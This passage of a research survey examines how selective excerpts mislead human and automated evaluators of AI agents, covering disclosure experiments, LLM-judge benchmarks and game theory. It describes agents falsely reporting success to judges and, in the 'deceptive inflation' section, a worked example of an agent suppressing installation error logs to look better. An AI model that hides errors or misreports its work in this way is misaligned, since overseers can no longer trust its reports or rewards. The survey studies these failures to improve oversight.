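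Neglect was also higher when the visible numbers were harder to work with. In one task, some participants saw 150, 104, 148 and 114, while others saw 130 four times. Both groups could work out that every missing number was a 70. Across such tasks, neglect averaged 0.13 with the simple numbers and was 0.2 to 0.3 higher with the complicated ones. Enke suggests that people who are busy with the arithmetic have less attention left for what is missing. Watching video may be even more demanding, but the experiment did not test this.

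Average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30, and median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10, when participants saw a one-sentence hint to pay attention to the numbers that the computer did not show. Feedback did not have this effect. One group first completed six practice tasks and learned the true average and their earnings after every two tasks, but they then neglected the missing numbers as much as people without practice.

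Enke found the same pattern in earlier experiments, in which the computer drew 15 numbers instead of six. Participants in those experiments could also revise their estimates after seeing the answers of two other people who had received the same selected numbers, but most kept their original answers. Asking evaluators to compare their opinions may therefore do little to correct for excerpts that none of them saw.

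### Advertisements and other people's investments

Selection neglect also occurs with more familiar evidence. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that investment companies advertise their better funds. The median performance rank of the advertised funds was between the 79th and the 100th percentile. In one experiment, both novice investors and financial professionals treated advertised results as typical unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. In another experiment, a simple cue about the wider set of funds removed the error when the company was large and well known.

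In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found selection neglect in a game where people decide whether to invest after seeing the results of other people's investments. Projects that nobody invested in have no results. The error was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, probably because they rejected more of the bad projects. An evaluator might face a similar problem if a safety driver takes over from the parcel robot before most of its accidents, because a driver who prevents more accidents makes the recorded deliveries look safer.

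### When another person chooses the evidence

In Enke's task, a computer selected the numbers by a fixed rule. In disclosure experiments, another participant, the sender, chooses the evidence and earns more if the receiver forms a favourable opinion. The sender can't invent evidence but can leave some out. According to the theory of such games, receivers should assume that any evidence left out is unfavourable.

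In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would respond, and they withheld more when they expected to gain more from silence.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when senders have more evidence than they can show. Half of the 414 student participants were senders and half were receivers. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. The letter A, the most favourable of four letters, appeared on 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% of those in a yellow urn. The sender saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, then showed the receiver up to one or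 up to three of them. The receiver knew how many balls the sender had to choose from, and estimated the chance that the urn was red. Senders earned more for higher estimates, and receivers earned more for accurate ones.

The number of balls available greatly changes what an A means. If senders always show their best balls, Bayes' rule gives these chances that the urn is red:

| Balls the sender could choose from | Sender shows one A | Sender shows three As |
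|---|---|---|
| Only as many as they show | 82% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 93% |
| 50 | 50% | 53% |

With ten balls, a sender can find three As in about 90% of draws from a red urn but only 7% of draws from a yellow one. With 50 balls, the figures rise to nearly 100% and 89%, so showing three As is almost no evidence of which urn was used. The same applies to a robot that drives perfectly in either 45% or 10% of its deliveries. Three perfect deliveries are strong evidence of the higher rate if the operator picked them from ten recordings, but very weak evidence if the operator picked them from 50.

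Receivers only partly understood this. When a sender showed a single A, their average estimate was 82% if the sender had only that ball, which was exactly right, and 64% if the sender had 50 balls, which was too high. Across messages of similar quality, receivers lowered their estimates by about two thirds of the correct amount in three of the four comparisons, and by four fifths in the other.

The next table compares receivers' estimates with the best estimates possible given how the senders behaved. A correlation of 1 means the estimates always matched the colour of the urn, and 0 means they were unrelated to it.

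| Balls shown (at most) | Balls available | Average overestimate, in percentage points | Correlation with the urn's colour | Correlation for ideal receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.6 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 10 | 11.7 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 50 | 10.0 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.2 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 50 | 12.1 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

Three balls that senders picked from ten were at least as useful to receivers as three random ones. Showing three balls instead of one helped a lot when senders had ten to choose from, but not when they had 50. Asking for more excerpts may therefore do little if the operator can choose them from a very large set of recordings.

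Receivers also overestimated when senders showed nothing, by 9.9 points in the version with one ball and 14.6 in the version with three. These errors were about as large as those caused by selected balls. But senders with 10 or 50 balls almost always had something favourable to show, so silence was rare and selection caused most of the error. Farina and colleagues can explain the pattern by assuming that some receivers reason correctly and others take the evidence at face value, much like the two groups in Enke's experiment. They report similar conclusions from a second experiment with a different design.

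Experience reduced the problem but did not remove it. After each of the 30 rounds, participants saw the urn's colour and every ball the sender could have shown. In many versions, receivers became more sceptical over the rounds, while senders became more selective. The errors in the table come from the last 15 rounds, when participants had already had at least 15 rounds of feedback. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a separate experiment in which receivers did not become more sceptical when a sender could disclose two attributes instead of one, although senders expected them to.

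Some senders were more honest than their pay encouraged them to be. In the version with three balls out of 50, 17% belonged to a group that showed their best balls when the urn was red but often held them back when it was yellow. This made an A more informative. A program that always picks the highest-scoring excerpts never holds them back, so an evaluator used to human selectors could trust its choices too much.

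### Evaluators of agents

Selection neglect matters most when an evaluator judges a whole policy, for example to approve it or to decide that it needs no more training. A manager who averages the visible excerpts will overestimate how dangerous the parcel robot is if the excerpts were selected for near misses, and underestimate it if they were selected for smooth driving.

This error is less likely to affect the labels that train a reward model when evaluators only compare two clips, because they don't need to estimate anything about the rest of the run. It is more of a risk when they have to rate a whole run from part of it. For example, someone who has to score a forty-minute delivery after seeing only the first and last minute is in much the same position as Enke's participants.

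In other ways, judging an agent is harder than the laboratory tasks. Enke and Farina and colleagues both told participants how much evidence was missing, and Enke also told them the selection rule. Evaluators of agents often know neither. Even a perfect reasoner who is shown three perfect deliveries can't tell whether to be 99% or 53% sure that the robot is the better kind without knowing how many deliveries the operator had to choose from. But video can contain clues that numbers don't. If a summary of a city robot includes no road crossings, an evaluator who thinks to look for gaps can easily notice the omission.

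If people don't think of the excerpts they weren't shown, that could also explain why better summaries in the Pac-Man study made them more accurate but no more confident.

Most participants in the disclosure and number experiments were not trained raters, and they worked for only about an hour. Raters who label excerpts for weeks have more practice, but they may never learn what the selection rule left out. The feedback in Farina and colleagues' experiment was unusually complete, because receivers saw all the hidden balls after every round. Enke's participants learned only the true average. This may be why feedback did not help them, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

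The mistake may partly cancel out when people compare two policies. If the same rule picks the five worst moments from 1,000 deliveries by each robot, both robots look worse than they are, but the safer one may still look safer. The errors no longer cancel in this way if one robot made 50 deliveries and the other 2,000, because the second had far more chances to produce a terrible moment.

Enke's control group suggests that a simple remedy is to put something on the screen in place of the missing evidence. For the parcel robot, a line next to five near misses could state that the other 4,995 excerpts contained none. Enke tested the idea only with numbers. A developer could write such a line only after a person or a program had checked those 4,995 excerpts.

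## Tests of automated judges that see part of a run

The program that checks thousands of unseen excerpts is now often a language model, or a vision-language model that can also read images. Developers use such judges because the alternatives don't scale. Sun and colleagues needed about 800 hours of human work to label 1,019 computer-use runs. Hand-written checks take little computing power to run, but someone has to write one for every task, and they can be too rigid. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents, and the official checks recognised only 56% of the successful ones. One check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

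The simplest way to turn a verdict into a reward is to give a run 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. Developers also use verdicts as a filter, keeping only accepted runs and training the policy to imitate them. Sun and colleagues calculate that a modest training session needs 51,200 verdicts. These would cost about $4,000 from Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge they tested. Judges cost more the more they read, which gives developers a reason to show them less. Common choices are:

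- **The final reply:** the user's request and the agent's last message.
- **The last screenshot**, often with a list of the agent's actions.
- **Selected screenshots**, such as the last five or an even sample.
- **Every step:** all the actions and their results, sometimes with the agent's reasoning.

Studies measure the judges' errors in different ways. Suppose 30 of 100 deliveries succeed, and a judge accepts 25 of those along with 11 failures. It agrees with the correct labels on 84 deliveries. Its false-positive rate, the share of failures it accepts, is 11 out of 70, or 16%. Its precision, the share of accepted runs that succeeded, is 25 out of 36, or 69%, so nearly a third of the rewards it gives would go to failures.

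### Faults that the final reply doesn't show

To test whether a judge detects faults, researchers can plant some in correct runs and count how many it flags. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how this count can mislead. The test uses a simulated customer-support desk, where a written procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check eligibility. The agent then refunds the authorised amount or passes the case on, and its reply may state only what the records support.

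A script produces correct runs. A second program changes one step and replays the rest, so every response still comes from the simulator. The test set has 100 fault-free runs and 50 runs with each of six faults. All 400 labels are exact, and each faulty run has a fault-free original for comparison.

Mohammadi measures *paired discrimination*, which is how much more often a judge flags the faulty runs than their originals:

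$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\hat y(\tau_i) - \hat y(\tau_i^0)\big]$$

Here $\tau_i$ is a faulty run, $\tau_i^0$ is its original, and $\hat y$ is 1 if the judge flags a run and 0 otherwise. A judge scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and no originals, and 0 if it flags everything.

The main judge was a small open model with 14 billion parameters. In one version it saw only the request and the reply. In the other it saw every step and had instructions to check each one.

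| Fault | Reply-only judge: flagged | Reply-only judge: $\Delta$ | Step-checking judge: flagged | Step-checking judge: $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four types that leave the reply unchanged, such as skipping the eligibility check | 34–76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stopping early with a holding message | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adding an invented promise to the reply | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

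For the four types in the first row, the reply-only judge received the same text for the faulty run and its original, so it couldn't tell them apart. It still flagged up to 76% of these faults because it tended to flag certain kinds of reply, whether or not the run was faulty. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 correct replies about full-price refunds but none of the 50 about expired, non-refundable or other customers' orders. A fault type that occurred mostly in refund cases therefore looked easy to detect. When Mohammadi repeated the test on newer software for running the model, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of the same faults, and its discrimination was still zero.

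A smaller model with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of the 400 runs. It caught 99% of the faults, but its paired discrimination was about zero.

The step-checking judge raised no false alarms on the 100 fault-free runs, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs had faults, only about 55% of the judge's flags would be correct.

The judge did not reliably check the reply against the steps, even when it saw all of them. It caught 9 of the 50 invented promises, and 8 of those 9 had the same wording, an apology with a voucher. In one run that it missed, the reply claimed to have cancelled the customer's subscription, although nothing in the run mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with 92% confidence.

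### Evidence and instructions

The two versions of the judge differed in both their instructions and what they saw, so Mohammadi tested all four combinations to separate the effects. The table shows paired discrimination on the faults that leave the reply unchanged.

| What the judge saw | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0 | about 0 |
| Every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

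The judge detected none of these faults without seeing the steps, and it also needed the right instruction to detect them all. When it saw every step but was told to judge the reply, it still caught every refund for the wrong amount or without an eligibility check, but only 6 of the 50 cases in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy. Seeing the steps made no measurable difference for faults that changed the reply.

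Planted faults may also make step-checking look better than it would be in practice. Mohammadi had the 14-billion-parameter model run the support desk itself 60 times. Automatic checks found faults in 13 of these runs, all of them early stops. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the other 47. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. In the 7 faulty runs it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a resolution. The automatic checks can't detect invented promises, so some of the 47 runs may have had faults too.

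A judge's instructions also matter when people provide the labels. For *CUARewardBench*, the Youtu-Agent Team (2025) labelled 272 runs of agents using desktop software. The most accurate single judge, GLM-4.5V, accepted 29% of the failed runs when the prompt asked only whether the task had succeeded. It accepted 17% when the prompt also asked about redundant steps and the first error. However, it then rejected 23% of the successful runs instead of 7%, and its overall accuracy fell from 82% to 80%.

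The same judge also rated individual steps. When it saw the run only up to the step it was rating, it approved 55% of the harmful steps and rejected 11% of the good ones. When it saw the whole run, it approved 32% of the harmful steps and rejected 34% of the good ones. Accuracy barely changed, at 68% with the partial run and 67% with the whole one. The prompts also differed in other ways, which may explain some of the difference in ratings.

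### Choosing screenshots

If a parcel robot delivers a parcel and drives back to its depot, the last picture shows an empty robot. A judge that relies on this picture may conclude that the delivery failed. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of mistake *last-frame anchoring* in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. They collected human labels for 931 runs of agents using smartphone apps, then compared six judging methods, each with five models.

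A method that showed the last screenshot and a list of the elements on that screen was 76% to 84% accurate, depending on the model. A simple method that showed 48 evenly spaced screenshots and the agent's actions was more accurate with every model, at 85% to 91%, though its prompt was also different. But another method showed only the last screenshot, along with a written summary of the steps, and was the most accurate of the six methods with two of the models, at 86% and 87%.

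Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of the five existing methods judged wrongly. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, there were 48 such runs, and 30 of them were successes that the judges had rejected. The most common cause was last-frame anchoring, with 12 cases. More evidence doesn't reliably prevent this mistake, since four of the five methods used material from throughout the run, and at least three of those four must have been wrong each time. With Qwen2.5-VL as the judge, 71 of the 78 such runs were instead failures that the judges had accepted.

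Judges can process only a limited amount of input, so more screenshots may mean less detail in each. The next table compares four ways of using about the same total number of pixels.

| Screenshots | Share of original pixels kept | Accuracy, GPT-5-mini | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | all | 87.1% | 83.8% |
| 16 | 1/4 | 91.2% | 86.5% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 90.6% | 85.6% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 86.6% | 82.3% |

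Both models did best with 16 screenshots and worst with 192, probably because the smallest images were too blurred to read.

An alternative is to choose screenshots by their content. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, argue that one screenshot loses evidence from the middle of a run, while all of them can exceed what a model can process. Their method, WebJudge, works in three steps:

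1. A model reads the task and lists its requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. Screenshots that reach a set threshold go forward.
3. It judges the run from the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions.

WebJudge agreed with human labels on about 85% of runs. *StructAgent* (2026) tested a similar judge, built on Qwen3.5-27B. It agreed on 129 of 150 runs, accepted 7 failed runs and rejected 14 successful ones. The 7 wrongly accepted runs are 4.7% of all runs, so the false-positive rate among failed runs must be higher.

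Like the importance scores used for policy summaries, this selection can miss what nobody thought to look for. If the task is to order one lamp, a screenshot showing an accidental order for another item might score low and never reach the final step.

### The agent's own account

In most of these tests the judge also reads text that the agent wrote about its own actions. Lù and colleagues gave this text to a judge based on GPT-4o mini, along with a screenshot of the final page, a text version of the page's structure, both or neither.

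| Final page shown as | Precision | Share of successes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and text | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Text only | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

Precision was lower with both forms than with the screenshot alone, and Lù and colleagues conclude that the extra information distracted the judge. But the difference is only 2.4 points, and the judge recognised more successes with both. It is clearer that the judge lost little precision when it couldn't see the page at all. None of the 12 judges they tested reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one accepted had failed.

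In some of the errors, the agent's account of its actions misled the judge. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a different product but wrote that it was the right one, and a judge without the screenshot believed it. In another run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge believed that too.

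Newer models have the same weakness. Sun and colleagues repeated their tests with parts of the input removed. Using different screenshots, for example the last three instead of the last five, changed the judges' average accuracy by less than half a point. Accuracy showed no trend as the number of screenshots varied from 1 to 16. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, and removing only the reasoning lowered it by 1.8.

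Average accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts change, which matters for training because each verdict is the reward for one run. Each change of screenshots reversed 5% to 7% of verdicts. This is no more than the judges' existing noise, since running the same judge twice on the same input, with some randomness in its answers, reversed 6% to 9%.

### How often judges accept failures

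Sun and colleagues compared 27 models on runs from websites, phones and desktop computers. They also report results for 284 hard runs, most of which the human annotators had disagreed on at first. The table shows four of the models and one small judge that Sun and colleagues trained.

| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | False-positive rate, all runs | False-positive rate, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|
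| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 20.2% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 7.8% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 53.7% | 98.5% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B (their own) | 86.1% | 14.0% | 42.4% |

GPT-5.2 accepted the fewest failed runs, partly because it was strict overall, and it also rejected 70% of the successful hard runs. Across all 27 models, two thirds of the errors came from accepting an unfinished task. In one example, the agent never ran a command the user had asked for, but the judge relied on the agent's account of the run over the evidence on the screen.

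Longer runs seem to be harder to judge. On OSWorld, a separate set of desktop tasks, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% for runs of more than 16 steps, and the false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that judges can't confirm from five screenshots that a long task is complete. Their finding that the number of screenshots made no difference overall casts some doubt on this, but they didn't report that test separately for long runs. The OSWorld labels also came from automatic checks, which make mistakes too.

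Requiring several judges to agree reduces false positives but leaves some runs without a verdict. The Youtu-Agent Team collected three judgments of each run, using two models and two different prompts, and kept a verdict only when all three agreed. By calculation from the team's results, this method accepted about 7% of the failed runs but gave no verdict on roughly a third of all runs. The team did not test the method in training.

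Wang and colleagues trained policies on judges' verdicts. They kept the smartphone agent and judging method the same and varied only the model behind the judge, testing three. A hand-written check was a fourth source of reward.

| Source of reward | Accuracy of the verdicts | Precision | Easy tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written check | 94.6% | – | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | – | 45.4% |
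| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% |

More accurate verdicts produced better policies. The last two judges were equally accurate, and the one that accepted fewer failures led to a slightly better policy. On the full set of tasks, that difference disappeared when the researchers compared the policies at the end of training instead of at their best, so it may be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show how the choice of screenshots affects training, because all the judges saw the same kind of selection.

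### Checking the environment

Some facts don't appear in any screenshot of a run, a problem theorists call partial observation. If the task is to take two photos, pictures of the camera app may not show whether the phone saved them. In *PRORE*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a judge that gathers more evidence from the phone. A language model turns the original task into a checking task, such as finding new photos in the gallery. After the first agent finishes, a second agent carries out the check on the same phone. The language model then compares the evidence from both runs and judges whether the first agent completed the task.

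In tests with three agents, Dai and colleagues gave four existing judging methods the whole run instead of only its last state. Each method's average accuracy rose, by between 1 and 11 points. The best of the four reached 88.4%, and ProRe reached 93.7%. The correct labels came from the tasks' own automatic checks.

The judge's accuracy depends on how the check is chosen. In one test, the judge accepted 16% of failed runs and rejected 6% of successful ones without any active checking. With checks produced by a simple rule, it accepted 6% of the failures but rejected 15% of the successes. With the full method, it accepted 7% of the failures and rejected 6% of the successes. The checking agent completed only about two thirds of its tasks, even though they are easier than the original tasks because the agent has to find something without changing it.

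In one *CUARewardBench* task, an agent had to shrink an image file to below 600 kilobytes, but no screenshot showed the file's size. Active checking would help in cases like this. However, of the GLM-4.5V judge's 53 errors, the team attributed only this one to evidence missing from the screenshots. In 16 cases the judge misread a screen, and in 19 it reasoned badly from what it had understood.

An inspection afterwards also can't reveal a fault that leaves no trace. If a support agent refunds the right amount without checking eligibility, the customer's account looks the same as if the agent had followed the procedure. Only a record of the steps would show that the agent skipped the check.

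## Game theory: selection when the policy has a stake in the verdict

An agent that skips a required check finishes sooner, and it loses no reward if the judge never sees the steps. Reinforcement learning will then make skipping more common, even if nothing in the policy represents the judge. A *strategic policy* is one whose behaviour has adapted, through training or planning, to what evaluators will see. The rule for selecting excerpts changes such a policy's behaviour as well as the evaluators' judgments.

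### Training on what the evaluator believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe this effect mathematically. In their model, the policy has access to the full situation, while the evaluator sees only part of each run and forms a belief about the rest. The evaluator compares two runs by the total reward they expect under that belief, with the same noise as in the Bradley-Terry model. The fitting procedure ignores the belief and treats each answer as a judgment of the full run. It therefore learns this score:

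$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\, G(\tau')$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $O(\tau)$ is what the evaluator sees of it, and $G$ is the true total reward. $B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))$ is the probability the evaluator assigns to $\tau'$ being the actual trajectory. Two trajectories that look the same to the evaluator get the same score, however much they differ. Training then maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the policy's average score, instead of $J$, its average true reward.

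A run's overestimation error is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which $G$ exceeds $G_{\text{obs}}$, or zero. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be a policy's averages of the two. Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparison with a reference policy, for which they use the truly best one:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher $E^+$ than the reference and also a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better, and evaluators overestimate it more.
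- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower $E^-$ than the reference but also a lower $J$. Evaluators underestimate it less, but it does worse. The researchers compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting recounting last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next.

Their theorem concerns cases where the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. The policy that looks best must then show at least one of the two faults. The reason is a simple identity:

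$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be higher. Either $E^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or $E^-$ is lower, which is overjustification.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons. It also assumes that the same run always looks the same to the evaluator, which is true with a fixed selection rule but not with a random draw of excerpts. Finally, it assumes that the evaluator's beliefs don't depend on which policy produced the run. An evaluator who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would be right on average, because they could work out its expected reward without watching anything.

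### Hidden errors in an installation log

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running software on graphics processors. The evaluator reads only the log. If the agent adds an option that discards error messages, a failed installation leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. The drivers are worth 1, and a successful CUDA installation adds 10. A failed one subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts another 1. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator suspects a hidden failure with some probability.

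The table compares two cases. In the first, installation succeeds half the time and the evaluator's suspicion is 50%. In the second, it succeeds 10% of the time and the suspicion is 90%.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | First case: true average | First case: as judged | Second case: true average | Second case: as judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
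| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training selects the policy that hides errors, which is an example of deceptive inflation. A visible failure scores −4. A hidden failure has a true value of −5 but scores −2, because the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent just stopped. Training would favor the policy that leaves errors visible only if the evaluator put the probability of a hidden failure above 83%.

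In the second case, stopping is best, but the suspicious evaluator marks down the short log left by stopping. Training instead selects an attempt that will probably fail, because its log shows that the agent hid nothing. This overjustification lowers true reward by 3.5 points. No level of suspicion would make training select stopping. Stopping always leaves the ambiguous log, while trying CUDA with errors hidden sometimes ends in a visible success, so that policy always looks better to the evaluator than stopping.

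Lang and colleagues also trained policies on this example with a simulated evaluator and a 50% chance of success. The policies switched from hiding errors to logging them at the level of suspicion the formula predicts.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the same framework to observations of a whole run, which fits excerpt selection more closely. It defines a policy's evaluation error as $J_{\text{obs}} - J$. An inferior policy can look best only if its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least the difference in their true rewards. In the first case above, hiding errors lowers true reward by 0.5 points and raises evaluation error by 1.5.

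An error shared by all policies doesn't change their ranking. For example, judging two robots by their worst moments doesn't change which one ranks higher if it lowers both scores equally. If the errors in any two policies' scores differ by at most 1 point, the highest-scoring policy is at most 1 point worse than the best one. A selection rule therefore needs to limit how much a policy can raise its score by changing which excerpts the rule shows.

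### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

Some of these errors arise because the learner treats judgments of an excerpt as judgments of the robot's full behaviour. If developers knew what evaluators believed the robot had done, they could fit the reward model to that behaviour instead. Suppose an evaluator praises a clip because they think the robot left a parcel on the doorstep, when it dropped the parcel behind a hedge. The learner should credit doorstep deliveries.

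This works only if the labels leave no harmful ambiguity. Lang and colleagues prove that some return functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited labels and exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs. Let $G'$ be a change to the true return function $G$, where some reward function could produce $G'$. If $G'$ averages to zero under the evaluator's belief after every possible observation, then $G$ and $G + G'$ lead to the same labels. The labels determine the return function up to a constant only if no nonzero $G'$ has this property.

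The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent chose to discard errors, so the labels determine only an average of the rewards for the two cases. A learner could predict every label while hugely rewarding success with errors discarded and hugely penalizing success with errors logged, and a policy trained on that reward would hide its errors.

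Another of the paper's examples passes. An agent installs Python and can then stop or install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation prints nothing, so the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. But comparisons between other runs determine the value of stopping. Suppose stopping is worth 1, the evaluator sees the ambiguous log and assigns a 90% chance that NumPy was installed silently, and the labels imply a score of 5.5 for that log. The silent success must then be worth 6, because $0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 1 = 5.5$.

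The researchers compared the two kinds of learner in four versions of these examples. The standard learner never found the best policy. The learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it three times, although in one case the labels were ambiguous and the researchers attribute the success to luck. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return. When ambiguity does remain, some of the return functions that fit the labels lead to worse policies than the standard method's.

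Nobody can write down what an evaluator believes about every possible forty-minute delivery. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs by features, such as how many parcels arrived and how many times the robot hit a kerb. Each observation gives a list of believed feature strengths, and the labels determine the return of every possible run if every feature combination that can occur is a weighted sum of these lists. If evaluators always believe there was one bump per parcel, their beliefs are (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, and the labels determine only the combined value of a parcel and a bump. Adding one kind of excerpt that evaluators read as (1, 0), meaning one parcel and no bumps, would let the labels determine each value separately.

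Their method doesn't need an exact copy of the evaluator's beliefs. A more flexible model is enough if it can represent every return and every pattern of feedback that the true beliefs allow, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal representations of large pre-trained models. The paper is theoretical, so it is still unknown whether such models match real evaluators closely enough.

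### Why silence unravels in theory

Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator's observations depend on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) models an assistant whose actions can directly affect what the human observes. In the extreme case, the policy or its operator chooses all the evidence, like a seller describing a product.

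Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argues that a seller who can withhold information but can't lie can't mislead rational buyers by leaving things out. Suppose a seller has a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller promises "at least six" on the label, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

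The same reasoning applies to an operator who knows what percentage of a robot's deliveries went well. Suppose every figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the operator can publish a verified figure or say nothing. If evaluators assumed that a silent operator had an average robot, every operator with a figure above 50 would publish. Silence would then suggest an average of 25, so operators between 25 and 50 would publish too. This continues until only an operator with a figure of zero has no reason to publish. Economists call this *unravelling*.

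The argument depends on several assumptions, and small changes to them let bad operators stay silent:

- Publishing is free. If it costs the operator the equivalent of 10 points, those below 20 say nothing.
- Evaluators know that the operator has the figure. Suppose 5% of operators have lost their records by accident and can't prove it. Those with figures below about 18 can then pretend to be among them. If half have lost their records, the limit rises to 41. Ronald Dye published a model of this kind in 1985.
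- Statements are true or easy to check.
- Evaluators assume the worst about whatever is missing. In the disclosure experiments by Jin and colleagues, many people did not.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data, and makes the second assumption explicit. The salesman discloses everything if the buyer can detect withholding, that is, can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, revisits Milgrom's model and identifies conditions for unravelling when receivers have more general preferences.

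A second version of Milgrom's model is closer to excerpt selection. The salesman has $N$ observations, but the buyer can take in only $k$ of them. In one equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour), the salesman always shows the $k$ most favourable, and the buyer assumes that every hidden observation is no better than the worst one shown. So even a fully rational evaluator who has time for only twenty excerpts gets a selected sample if the operator chooses them.

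### Limited checking and selected samples

Evidence chosen by an interested party can still be useful if the evaluator sets the rules. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who can check only one of two facts. Suppose a robot has one score for safety and one for punctuality, both between 0 and 1, with every combination equally likely. It deserves approval if the scores add up to at least 1.

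An evaluator who always checks safety and approves when the score is at least 0.5 is wrong 25% of the time. If the operator instead chooses which score to show, and the evaluator approves when that score is at least two thirds, the error rate falls to 16.7%. The paper proves that no other rule does better. The operator's choice makes a high score easier to find, and the stricter threshold accounts for that choice.

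For other questions, the evaluator should check at random. Suppose a robot either passes or fails on each of three routes, all eight combinations are equally likely, and it deserves approval if it passes at least two. The evaluator can check only one route. The best rule is to ask the operator to name two routes that the robot passes, then check one of them at random. Robots that pass exactly one route are approved half the time, which gives an error rate of 18.75%. Any rule without randomness is wrong at least 25% of the time. Random checks can therefore help even when, as here, the operator faces no penalty for a false claim.

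In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) ask whether the best results from a larger set are more or less informative than the same number of random results. That depends on how luck is distributed. Suppose half of all robots are good, a good robot scores 1 point more per run on average than a bad one, and luck has a standard deviation of 1 point. The evaluator sees one score and knows how the operator chose it.

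| Distribution of luck | Error rate, one random run | Error rate, best of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | 31% | 19% |
| Exponential (long tail of very lucky runs) | 18% | 31% |

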